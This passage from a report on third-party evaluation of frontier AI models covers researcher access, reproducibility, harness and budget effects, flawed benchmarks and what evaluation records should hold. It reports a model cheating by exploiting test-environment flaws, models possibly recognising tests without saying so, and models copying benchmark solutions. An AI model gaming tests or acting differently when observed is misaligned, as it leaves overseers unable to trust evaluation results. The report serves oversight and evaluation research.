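Developers still have good reasons to invite these institutes. The institutes can draw on government knowledge of cyberattacks and weapons that few private evaluators have, and a developer may benefit from being able to say that a government tested its model. But a company that is under pressure to release, or that expects a bad result, has the least reason to invite them.

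### Researchers without an invitation

Anyone with an account can test a released model, but the terms of service often forbid the most informative tests, such as attempts to bypass safeguards or obtain harmful output. Developers have good reason for these rules, because they cannot easily tell from a few prompts whether a user is a researcher or a criminal. But a researcher who breaks the rules may lose the account in the middle of a study or face a legal claim.

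In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two safe harbours as a remedy, one legal and one technical. Under the legal one, developers would commit not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. The technical one would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting independent institutions such as universities vouch for the researchers. The technical safe harbour is at least as important in practice, since a company can end a study by closing an account without going to court.

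American law has changed only a little. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research, but this policy does not stop a company from suing or closing a researcher's account. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from the law against bypassing technical locks.

The most substantial protection since then is in the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to released models with systemic risk, including the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, where these exist. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for their testing. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or endanger public safety,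 and must follow the developer's disclosure policy.

This promise includes both halves of the 2024 proposal but covers fewer researchers. The developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators and decides who meets them. Researchers who are rejected or never apply are still subject to the ordinary terms of service. To close that gap, developers would need to extend the promise to anyone who follows the same conditions, or let an independent body decide who qualifies.

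### Compulsion or cooperation?

Cooperation has produced the deepest access so far. No law required Anthropic to let METR use its internal tools and talk to its staff. A formal investigation could easily make those conversations less open, because engineers are more careful when an answer could lead to a fine, and lawyers may want to check every document. The Commission would also need enough skilled people to use the access, and 40 safety staff could not closely examine every leading developer at once. If the demands became too heavy, a company might delay a model's release in Europe or keep it out altogether.

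The main weakness of cooperation is that it works best with the companies that need it least. OpenAI's narrower terms show that access depends heavily on the developer's willingness. The Commission found the documents that companies provided voluntarily insufficient, even when those companies had publicly disclosed their incidents. A developer that gives evaluators a month may fall behind a rival that gives them four days, whereas a legal minimum would impose the same delay on both.

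Some European governments want to combine the two approaches. *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* (UA.News, citing Politico) reports that Hungary has proposed placing external evaluators inside the companies that develop advanced models. A law could require these placements but could not make employees volunteer what they know.

Compulsion therefore works best for access that is easy to specify and that a reluctant developer is most likely to cut: at least 20 business days of access before release, a version of the model with the safeguards off, and the records behind the company's main safety claims. Evaluators and developers can negotiate deeper access beyond this. The EU comes closest to this arrangement, but its strongest powers may begin only when a model goes on sale. Extending those powers to the weeks before release would help evaluators more than raising the fines.

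## Why do evaluations of the same model give different results?

Two teams with full access to the same model can report very different scores. Part of the difference is chance, which more runs will reduce. The rest comes from differences in the exact model version, the software around it, the computing budget, the test questions and the scoring, which can matter far more than chance. A developer that dislikes a result can blame any of these differences, so an evaluation body needs to know which ones could have changed the verdict.

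### Three standards for a checkable result

A result is repeatable if the same team gets it again with the same setup. It is reproducible if another team gets it with the original materials or, as Paskov and colleagues put it, with the same input data, code, computational methods and evaluation conditions. It is replicable if another team reaches the same conclusion with its own tasks and software. Researchers use these words inconsistently, and some swap "reproducible" and "replicable", so a contract should describe the standard it requires instead of just naming it.

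Suppose the model in the invented break-in test fails every exercise. If the team repeats the test and the model fails again, the first result probably wasn't a fluke. If a second team reproduces the failure with the same prompts and tools, the first team probably didn't misreport it. But if one of those tools is broken, every team that uses it will see the model fail. A team that builds its own exercises is much more likely to find the problem.

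A decision to release a model because it lacks a dangerous ability should therefore rest on a replicated conclusion. If there is time for only one outside team, its result should at least be reproducible, so that others can check it for errors later. Paskov and colleagues accept that reproducibility may not suit every kind of evaluation, but they want evaluators to justify leaving it out.

A finding that the model has the ability needs much less support. One complete break-in proves the ability, provided that a second team checks the transcript and the test environment. Waiting for replication would only delay the response to a danger that the evaluator has already demonstrated. Measuring how often the model succeeds does take many runs.

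### Sampling and rounding

The software that runs a model normally picks at random among the possible next pieces of text, favouring the more probable ones. An evaluator can set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable piece. In theory, the same prompt then produces the same answer every time.

Models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from their choice of words. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which an open model received the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Then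 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Rounding can cause the same model to give different answers to the same prompt. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If it keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, so the evaluator's answer can depend on how busy the server is. If two possible next tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

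When the researchers fixed the order of the additions for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slowed the model down. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two fixed versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to a second widely available program for running models. Evaluators who run an open model themselves can use the method, but for a closed model they need the developer to switch it on.

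Reproducing a run exactly helps evaluators trace a fault or settle a dispute over whether a transcript is genuine. It doesn't make a success rate more accurate, because a hundred identical runs contain no more information than one. To estimate how often the model succeeds, evaluators still have to let the runs differ.

### A new version under the same name

The company that hosts a model can also change it between two tests. The host may store the weights with less precision to save money, limit how much text the model can read at once, or misconfigure the software, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance that evaluators from ten governments completed in July 2026. An overall score may not reveal the change, so the guidance recommends running a small sample first, comparing the results with published scores and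 investigating any large discrepancy.

For an unreleased model, the only scores to compare against usually come from the developer. If an evaluator's scores match them, that is mildly reassuring, but both teams may have used the same weak setup.

Developers also keep training models without renaming them. AISI tests hacking ability in "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to take over step by step. AISI estimates that one 32-step range, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower. A newer checkpoint of the same model, which AISI received later, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI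 cyber capability advancing?*. If a report gives Mythos Preview's score without naming the checkpoint, readers can't tell which set of results it refers to.

### Harness and budget

The harness can make an even bigger difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the model must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

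With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories to fit into its working memory. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
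|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Changing the effort setting moved Astra's score by 45 points with the Standard harness but had little effect with the Provider Adapter. Even at the lowest effort setting, Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter than its best score with the Standard harness. The two headline figures also come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every effort level, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness.

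OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after the company changed two settings. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness had also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the company's explanation.

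ARC Prize keeps both harnesses because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A safety evaluation usually needs the higher score, since an attacker would use those features too. To measure progress, evaluators have to keep the harness the same. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On the same harness, the comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

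A token budget, which caps how much text the model can process during a task, creates a similar conflict. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task in its main set of short cyber tasks to keep results comparable over the years, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. AISI explains elsewhere that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts them off first and makes the model look unable to sustain long work. None of the models AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks in the short set with the cap in place, and on the sixth as well once AISI removed the cap.

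The effect also appears outside hacking. The Decoder, citing AISI's research, reports that success rates on software engineering tasks rose by about 25% when the budget went from one million to ten million tokens. In cybersecurity, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when given more than ten million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do.

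A larger token budget might produce more successes, however large the current one is. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, the most AISI gave it on the cyber ranges. Evaluators should report results at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, they should treat it as a minimum. They can choose the largest budget by estimating how much a serious attacker would be willing to spend.

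### Which successes count?

Two teams can give identical transcripts different scores. Evaluators often use another AI model to grade open-ended answers, and different graders may apply the same scoring guide differently. The International Network's guidance recommends checking the grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

Even if every grader agrees on every attempt, the way the evaluator combines the attempts can change the result. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each try, and the evaluator allows five tries. The average success rate is 20%. If one success is enough, the model passes about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). If it needs at least three, it passes only about 6% of the time. The one-success rule is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying, while the three-success rule is more informative for a company that wants to rely on the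 model.

Cheating by the model makes this choice much harder. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon" on software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits flaws in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

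| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual method, probably makes the model look weaker than it is, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

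The interval for the usual method, 5 to 40 hours, contains neither of the other two estimates. It measures only the uncertainty that remains once the scoring rule is fixed. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40" would have greatly overestimated how much METR knew.

METR didn't consider any of the numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI. That conclusion may well be correct, but it relies partly on figures from the company whose model was being evaluated. Another team might find a different amount of cheating, since METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect it.

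### Faulty test questions

Some tests mark correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming problems, asks a model to fix a reported fault in real software and then runs hidden checks on the fix. OpenAI helped clean up the set in 2024, when three experts reviewed each candidate problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some checks required a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

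The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 often failed, which makes it about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If nobody could pass those honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The audit would also have missed most checks that were too lenient, because it covered failures and a lenient check lets wrong solutions pass.

OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Each of the three models it questioned, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Strict checks lowered the scores and remembered answers raised them, so nobody can work out a model's true ability from its total score.

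In February OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, but the number judged broken depended on who reviewed them. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 to be broken, while human engineers judged 249.

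The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI found that roughly 30% of the test's tasks are broken, so a model that passed only the sound tasks could score no more than about 70%. Models that scored higher must have passed some broken tasks, either because the checks accepted incomplete fixes or because the models guessed or remembered what the checks required. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

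Both benchmarks were easy to reproduce because the tasks were public, but every team that ran them reproduced the same faults. OpenAI uses results like these in its safety decisions, so tests that reject correct solutions could lead it to miss a dangerous level of ability. Developers and evaluators should audit a sample of both passes and failures before they rely on a benchmark for such a decision.

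### Models that recognise the test

A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may do so every time, making the result repeatable but misleading. A second team with a more realistic environment might see different behaviour. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo, which also had early access, found that Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested.

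Apollo's result is hard to interpret because Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised just as many without writing it down. According to the international guidance, a model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it. Repeating the same test would not settle the question, but running it in more and less realistic environments might. If the model behaves worse in the more realistic ones, the evaluator should give those results more weight.

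### How large is the error from chance?

A standard formula can estimate how much results vary by chance, but not the effect of a bad harness or a broken question. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* independent attempts, the standard error of its success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). In about 95% of such tests, the true rate will be within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate. For 60 successes in 100 attempts, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 4.9 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many attempts.

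The formula assumes that the attempts are unrelated, but they often aren't. A test might include five questions about the same computer program. If the model misunderstands the program, it may get all five wrong, so the five answers contain less information than five answers about different programs. To correct for this, the evaluator multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of questions in each group and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

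If the 100 questions come in 20 groups of five and *ρ* is 0.5, the multiplier is √3, or about 1.7. The standard error grows from 4.9 to 8.5 points, and the likely range widens to between 43% and 77%. This is about the same precision as 33 independent questions would give. The same problem arises with repeated attempts at one task, so ten attempts at each of ten tasks are not a hundred independent tests of a general ability.

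AISI estimates the uncertainty of a time horizon by simulation. It draws a new random sample from its tasks and then from the runs of each task, recalculates the result, and repeats this 1,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on the particular tasks and runs. Resampling can't make up for missing tasks, though. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and hundreds more runs on those six would reveal little about how a model would do on a seventh.

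When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator can reduce the error by comparing their results question by question. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and the other gets 70. If the evaluator treats these as separate tests, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so it could be chance. But suppose the higher-scoring model was right on 14 questions that the other got wrong, and wrong on only four that the other got right. The models had the same result on the other 82 questions, so the difficulty of those questions no longer adds noise to the comparison. The margin shrinks to about 8 points, so the 10-point gap is good evidence of a real difference.

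### Is the newer Mythos Preview better?

In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the range twice as often as the older one, but AISI made only ten attempts with each, so the improvement is less clear than it looks. With so few attempts, the usual formula for the standard error is unreliable. If all ten fail, for example, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that success is impossible.

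The Wilson interval works better for small numbers. Its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. After ten failures, it runs from 0% to about 28%. For the older checkpoint, with 3 successes in 10, it runs from about 11% to 60%. For the newer one, with 6 in 10, it runs from about 31% to 83%. The two intervals share everything from 31% to 60%, so both versions could easily have the same true success rate.

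Intervals can overlap even when a difference is unlikely to be chance, so it is worth testing the difference directly. Together, the two versions succeeded in nine of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time, which is far too often to conclude from these runs that the newer version is better.

The newer checkpoint is probably still better, because it also completed Cooling Tower three times, which the older one never did, and further training normally makes a model more capable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint, or up to four billion tokens per checkpoint at 100 million tokens per run. Comparing how far each run got would take fewer tokens. The older checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average,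 and a failure at step 31 is much more worrying than a failure at step 3.

The comparison matters for deciding whether a developer may rely on a test of an earlier checkpoint when it releases a later one. Ten runs with each version are too few to justify that. Many other safety decisions don't depend on the comparison, because three completed attacks had already shown that the older checkpoint could take over a small, weakly defended network without human help.

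### What to settle before the first run

An evaluator who chooses the rules after seeing the scores can pick the ones that give the result they prefer, even without meaning to. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a developer eager to release the model could have cited a result of 11.3 hours, while a critic could have cited one of more than 270 hours. A standard should therefore require both sides to agree in advance on the model version, the harness, the budget, the number of runs and the scoring rule.

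The agreement should specify the exact checkpoint and which safeguards are on. If the developer replaces the checkpoint, the evaluator should at least rerun the tasks closest to the danger threshold. The standard should require a common harness for comparing models and the strongest available harness for finding the most a model can do.

Evaluators can fix the harness in advance and still have room for elicitation. The international guidance suggests experimenting on one part of the test questions and keeping the rest, typically 20% to 30%, for the final measurement. Evaluators can change whatever they like during the experiments, then fix the setup before they look at the remaining questions.

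The agreement should set a budget for tokens and time, and specify what happens if the score is still rising when the budget runs out. The number of runs should be large enough to detect the smallest difference that would change the decision. If a success rate of 5% would stop a release, ten runs are too few. If the developer's deadline doesn't leave time for enough runs, the two sides should agree beforehand to treat a lack of successes as inconclusive, not as evidence of safety.

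The scoring rule needs the most detail. It should specify what counts as a success, how to combine several attempts, and how to treat cheating, broken questions and disagreements between graders. Evaluators will still find unexpected faults during some tests, and they should be free to correct them if they also publish the result under the original rule.

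## What must be recorded so that others can check a result?

An evaluator who settles the rules before the first run must still show them to others and give someone the means to check the result. This rarely happens for the most important claims, a problem that *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidential inversion". In most machine learning research, a more important claim needs more open evidence, but in frontier AI safety the most important claims are often the hardest to reproduce.

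Researchers who report a score on ImageNet, an image recognition test, normally publish the code, the weights and the test set. A developer that reports how often its model refuses harmful requests usually gives only a summary figure. If it reports that outside testers found the model gave no dangerous help with weapons, it typically publishes a few sentences, without the test protocol or the threshold. A model's release can depend on the conclusion that it poses little systemic risk, yet there is often no traceable method behind that conclusion.

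The problem also affects developers that disclose a lot. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, and two British institutes published their own evaluations. But key sections of the risk assessment remain redacted, and outsiders still cannot reproduce the safety claims.

Vishwarupe and colleagues based this ranking on published transparency scores and did not try to rerun any tests. Part of the pattern has an innocent explanation, because the tests for the worst dangers are the most dangerous to publish. The researchers accept this but reject the idea that an unpublished test should support as strong a conclusion as a published one.

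### What the conference would require

Under the paper's proposal to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, authors would have to list every claim that a model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or ready for release. For each claim, they would state which version of the model they tested, the environment and surrounding software, and what remained uncertain. Benchmark scores that support no such claim would be exempt.

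The evidence would then fall into one of three tiers:

- **Public:** If publication is harmless, the authors release enough for a stranger to rerun the test.
- **Controlled:** If publication would create a serious risk, a confidential panel of five to seven experts examines the evidence and publishes a short statement on whether it supports the claim.
- **Restricted:** If even the panel cannot see the evidence, the authors may mention the claim as background but may not use it to argue that the model is below a threshold or ready for release.

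The rule for restricted evidence is the most useful part of the proposal because it would stop a developer from maintaining a conclusion while hiding the evidence for it. An evaluation body could adopt this rule without waiting for a conference.

The confidential review looks weaker. In the paper's invented example, a panel examines a claim, based on 2,400 prompts, that a model's help with weapons is below a threshold. The AI grader disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a sample, and nobody included that error in the calculation. At the same rate, about 190 of the 2,400 scores would be in doubt. The testers also gave the model no tools and made little effort to elicit its capabilities. The panel still finds the claim "adequately supported within the stated scope" and lists these problems as caveats. A careful evaluation body should withhold approval until the evaluator shows that the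 doubtful scores could not change the verdict.

A conference is also an awkward place to enforce these rules. Developers make many of their release claims in system cards, which no conference reviews, and peer review could easily finish after the model is on sale. The paper responds that developers value the prestige of peer review and will accept conditions to get it, but its pilot would cover at most five papers per conference.

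### Five lists of what to record

Several other documents describe what evaluators should record. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks them to keep full logs of the model's work and the grader's decisions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance, AI 800-2, with comments open until March 2026. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, is a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests.

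In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a database that traces each published score to its evidence. For example, it traces GPT-5's score of 0.994 on the mathematics test MATH to Artificial Analysis, which measured the model's accuracy on a 500-question version called MATH-500. Readers can then see whether two "MATH" scores come from the same test.

| Document | What to record | What it leaves out | Status |
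|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS proposal | Claim and scope; prompts; grader instructions; scoring guide; checkpoint; uncertainty | Claims outside conference papers | Proposal |
| International Network | Full logs; model version and host; code version; settings; each elicitation change; whether safeguards were on | Tests of safeguards, behaviour and human uplift; most issues specific to AI agents; interpretation of results | Voluntary guidance |
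| NIST AI 800-2 | Objectives, benchmark choice, settings and code, in more detail than the International Network | Covers only automated benchmarks | Voluntary draft |
| STREAM | 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of exemplary reporting | Dangers other than chemical and biological ones | Voluntary checklist |
| Evaluation Cards | Path from score to metric; basic settings; harness, plan and limits for agents; who reported the score | Random seeds, hardware and decisions made before the run | Voluntary, with no penalty for gaps |

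The NeurIPS proposal, the International Network's guidance and Evaluation Cards all cover the model's identity, the test setup and the scoring. Because the International Network built on NIST's draft, the overlap between the two is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) confirms that the network's preliminary consensus in February already drew on the draft.

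An important omission from the International Network's guidance is human uplift, meaning how much a model helps a person beyond what they could do without it. NIST has started to fill this gap with a draft published on 24 November and open for comment until 22 February, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" is short for "super intelligence". Neither the NeurIPS proposal nor the International Network specifies how long anyone must keep the logs or the model, although a result is much harder to check without them.

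None of the five documents is binding. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to imposing a duty because, as the International Network points out, it requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility. A signatory would struggle to do that if its evaluators kept no logs. Elsewhere, an evaluation body can make any of these lists binding by including it in the access agreement.

### How much is missing?

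Reuel and colleagues applied their scheme to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the few settings needed to rerun the test. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of them, and the limit on answer length from 95.6%. The evaluation plan and limits were missing in every case where the model had to act over many steps.

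Both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the outside evaluators provided 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers provided none. Benchmark documentation was also sparse, with a median of about three of the 28 fields completed (10.7%).

For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to compare it with. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

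A determined reader could probably find more than the 96.5% figure suggests. The database draws on public leaderboards, evaluation software and contributions from volunteers, so it may lack a setting that appears only in the text of a system card. It also covers mostly ordinary benchmarks and provides little evidence about confidential tests of dangerous abilities.

Some of the missing information exists but is not public. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), which compared three developers' reports with STREAM, notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside organisations such as government institutes. Publishing more of those details would let a wider range of experts look for mistakes.

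### A complete record for one test

Suppose an outside evaluator has run the invented break-in test on a checkpoint that a developer wants to release. The table shows what a complete record might contain. Anyone can read the public fields, but only the evaluation body and a second evaluator can read the confidential ones. Sealed material can be opened only for a purpose agreed in advance, such as reviewing a disputed result or a later incident.

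| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | With safeguards off, the model succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts at each of 12 exercises | Public |
| Evaluator | Name, funding and ties to the developer | Public |
| Model version | Checkpoint name, date and fingerprint; helpful-only version with filters off | Public |
| Weights | Copy of the checkpoint and the software that runs it | Sealed |
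| Access | 20 business days; raw chain of thought; no fine-tuning | Public |
| Plan | Number of attempts, budget and scoring rule, dated before the first run | Public |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and 10 million tokens per attempt | Public |
| Harness | Exact code and prompts | Confidential |
| Elicitation | Nine setups tried on separate practice exercises, with the effect of each change | Summary public; full log confidential |
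| Exercises | Skills tested and time an expert needs; the 12 exercises themselves | Description public; exercises confidential |
| Reserve exercises | Six similar exercises that no model has seen | Sealed |
| Results | No successes in 60 attempts at each of 11 exercises; at the twelfth, no permitted successes and two by a forbidden shortcut | Public |
| Faults | 14 attempts repeated after a tool crashed | Number public; details confidential |
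| Transcripts | All 734 attempts, with tool outputs, network records and grading | Confidential |
| Limits | Fine-tuning might reveal more; the claim lapses if the developer changes the checkpoint | Public |
| Retention | Who keeps each item, for how long, and who may open it | Public |

The fingerprint, usually called a hash, is a short code computed from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The evaluator can publish the hashes of the exercises and transcripts without revealing their contents, and a second evaluator can later use them to confirm that nobody has altered the files.

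Readers can find a weakness in the claim from the public fields alone. Sixty failures in a row would be unlikely if the true success rate were 5%, so the first 11 exercises support the claim fairly well. But if the two shortcuts on the twelfth count as successes, the true rate there could be as high as 11%, and the claim fails. Readers could not have seen this in a system card that reported only "no successes in 720 attempts". A second evaluator should start with those two transcripts.

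Governments already publish records with some of these fields. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, says it draws on both CAISI's tests and the developer's reported results. Its appendices describe the benchmarks and evaluation setup.

### Checking a result that stays secret

A second evaluator with the same access can check the most, even without publication. They can reproduce the result with the original harness to check the first team's reporting, then try to replicate it with their own harness and the reserve exercises.

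Some government bodies could do this work even for very sensitive tests. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models, and that its agreements allow testing in classified settings.

A second evaluator may still repeat the first one's mistake if the developer gives both the same faulty version of the model. Reviewers may also lack the time to read every transcript. At five minutes each, the 734 transcripts would take about 61 hours to read, while Vishwarupe and colleagues budget 40 to 60 hours for a whole paper, shared among all the panel's members. A reviewer with that budget would have to read a sample, and should choose it without the developer's help.

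Sealed test sets address a different doubt, whether the model learned the answers in training. In July, NIST launched a programme that tests models on hidden questions from outside experts, which NIST promises to keep out of training, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* adds that participation is voluntary and that NIST warned against reading too much into early results because there are still few tasks.

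A more directly relevant example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve both good and harmful purposes. Scale AI developed it with CAISI, recently renamed CAISSI. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's Max Fenkell explains that the company withheld the data because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale has tested about 30 frontier models on the questions, and the best were roughly 67% accurate.

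Secrecy also makes faulty questions harder to find. Outsiders could audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public, but only people with permission can audit DualChem. A sealed set can leak through the developer's logs, so the developer should promise not to train on the logs, and the evaluator should retire questions after a few uses. In March, CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. This work might eventually reduce the need for such promises.

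Evaluators can use a preserved checkpoint to investigate questions that nobody thought of at the time. Anthropic, for example, learned only by rerunning its research model that the model usually continued the attack it had once stopped. Evaluators also need the test environment and the software that runs the model, because the weights alone may not reproduce the behaviour.

When a developer withdraws a model, an evaluator who relied on ordinary customer access can no longer test it. Even if the developer keeps the weights, it can refuse to run them or can substitute a different version. A published hash helps only if an independent party can inspect the file and confirm that the server is running it. Voluntary American guidance from October asks companies to preserve weights and test environments as far as an incident investigation requires, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA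 issue voluntary SI incident practices*. An access agreement should require the same preservation for every evaluation that supports a release, for as long as anyone uses the model and for some years afterwards. The developer can hold the copy, which avoids creating another target for thieves, but should need the evaluation body's consent to delete it.

Transcripts are cheaper to keep and remain useful after the model is gone. A second team can score them again under a different rule, as METR did when it calculated three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same attempts. Transcripts can also reveal problems that nobody noticed during the test. Anthropic found its January break-in about seven months later by searching old transcripts, so deleting them after six months would have destroyed the evidence.

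Transcripts can't show what the model would have done with better tools or more attempts, and they may omit its hidden reasoning. If a model has been withdrawn and only the transcripts remain, others can still check whether the evaluator described the test correctly, but they can't reproduce the result. The public record should then be updated to show that only the description can be checked.

### Would full disclosure help attackers?

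A developer could reasonably object that publishing the exercises, prompts and transcripts would teach criminals how to misuse the model, or spoil the test by putting the answers into future training data. The elicitation log is also sensitive, because it may show how to get the most out of a model with its safeguards off. These items are therefore confidential or sealed in the example.

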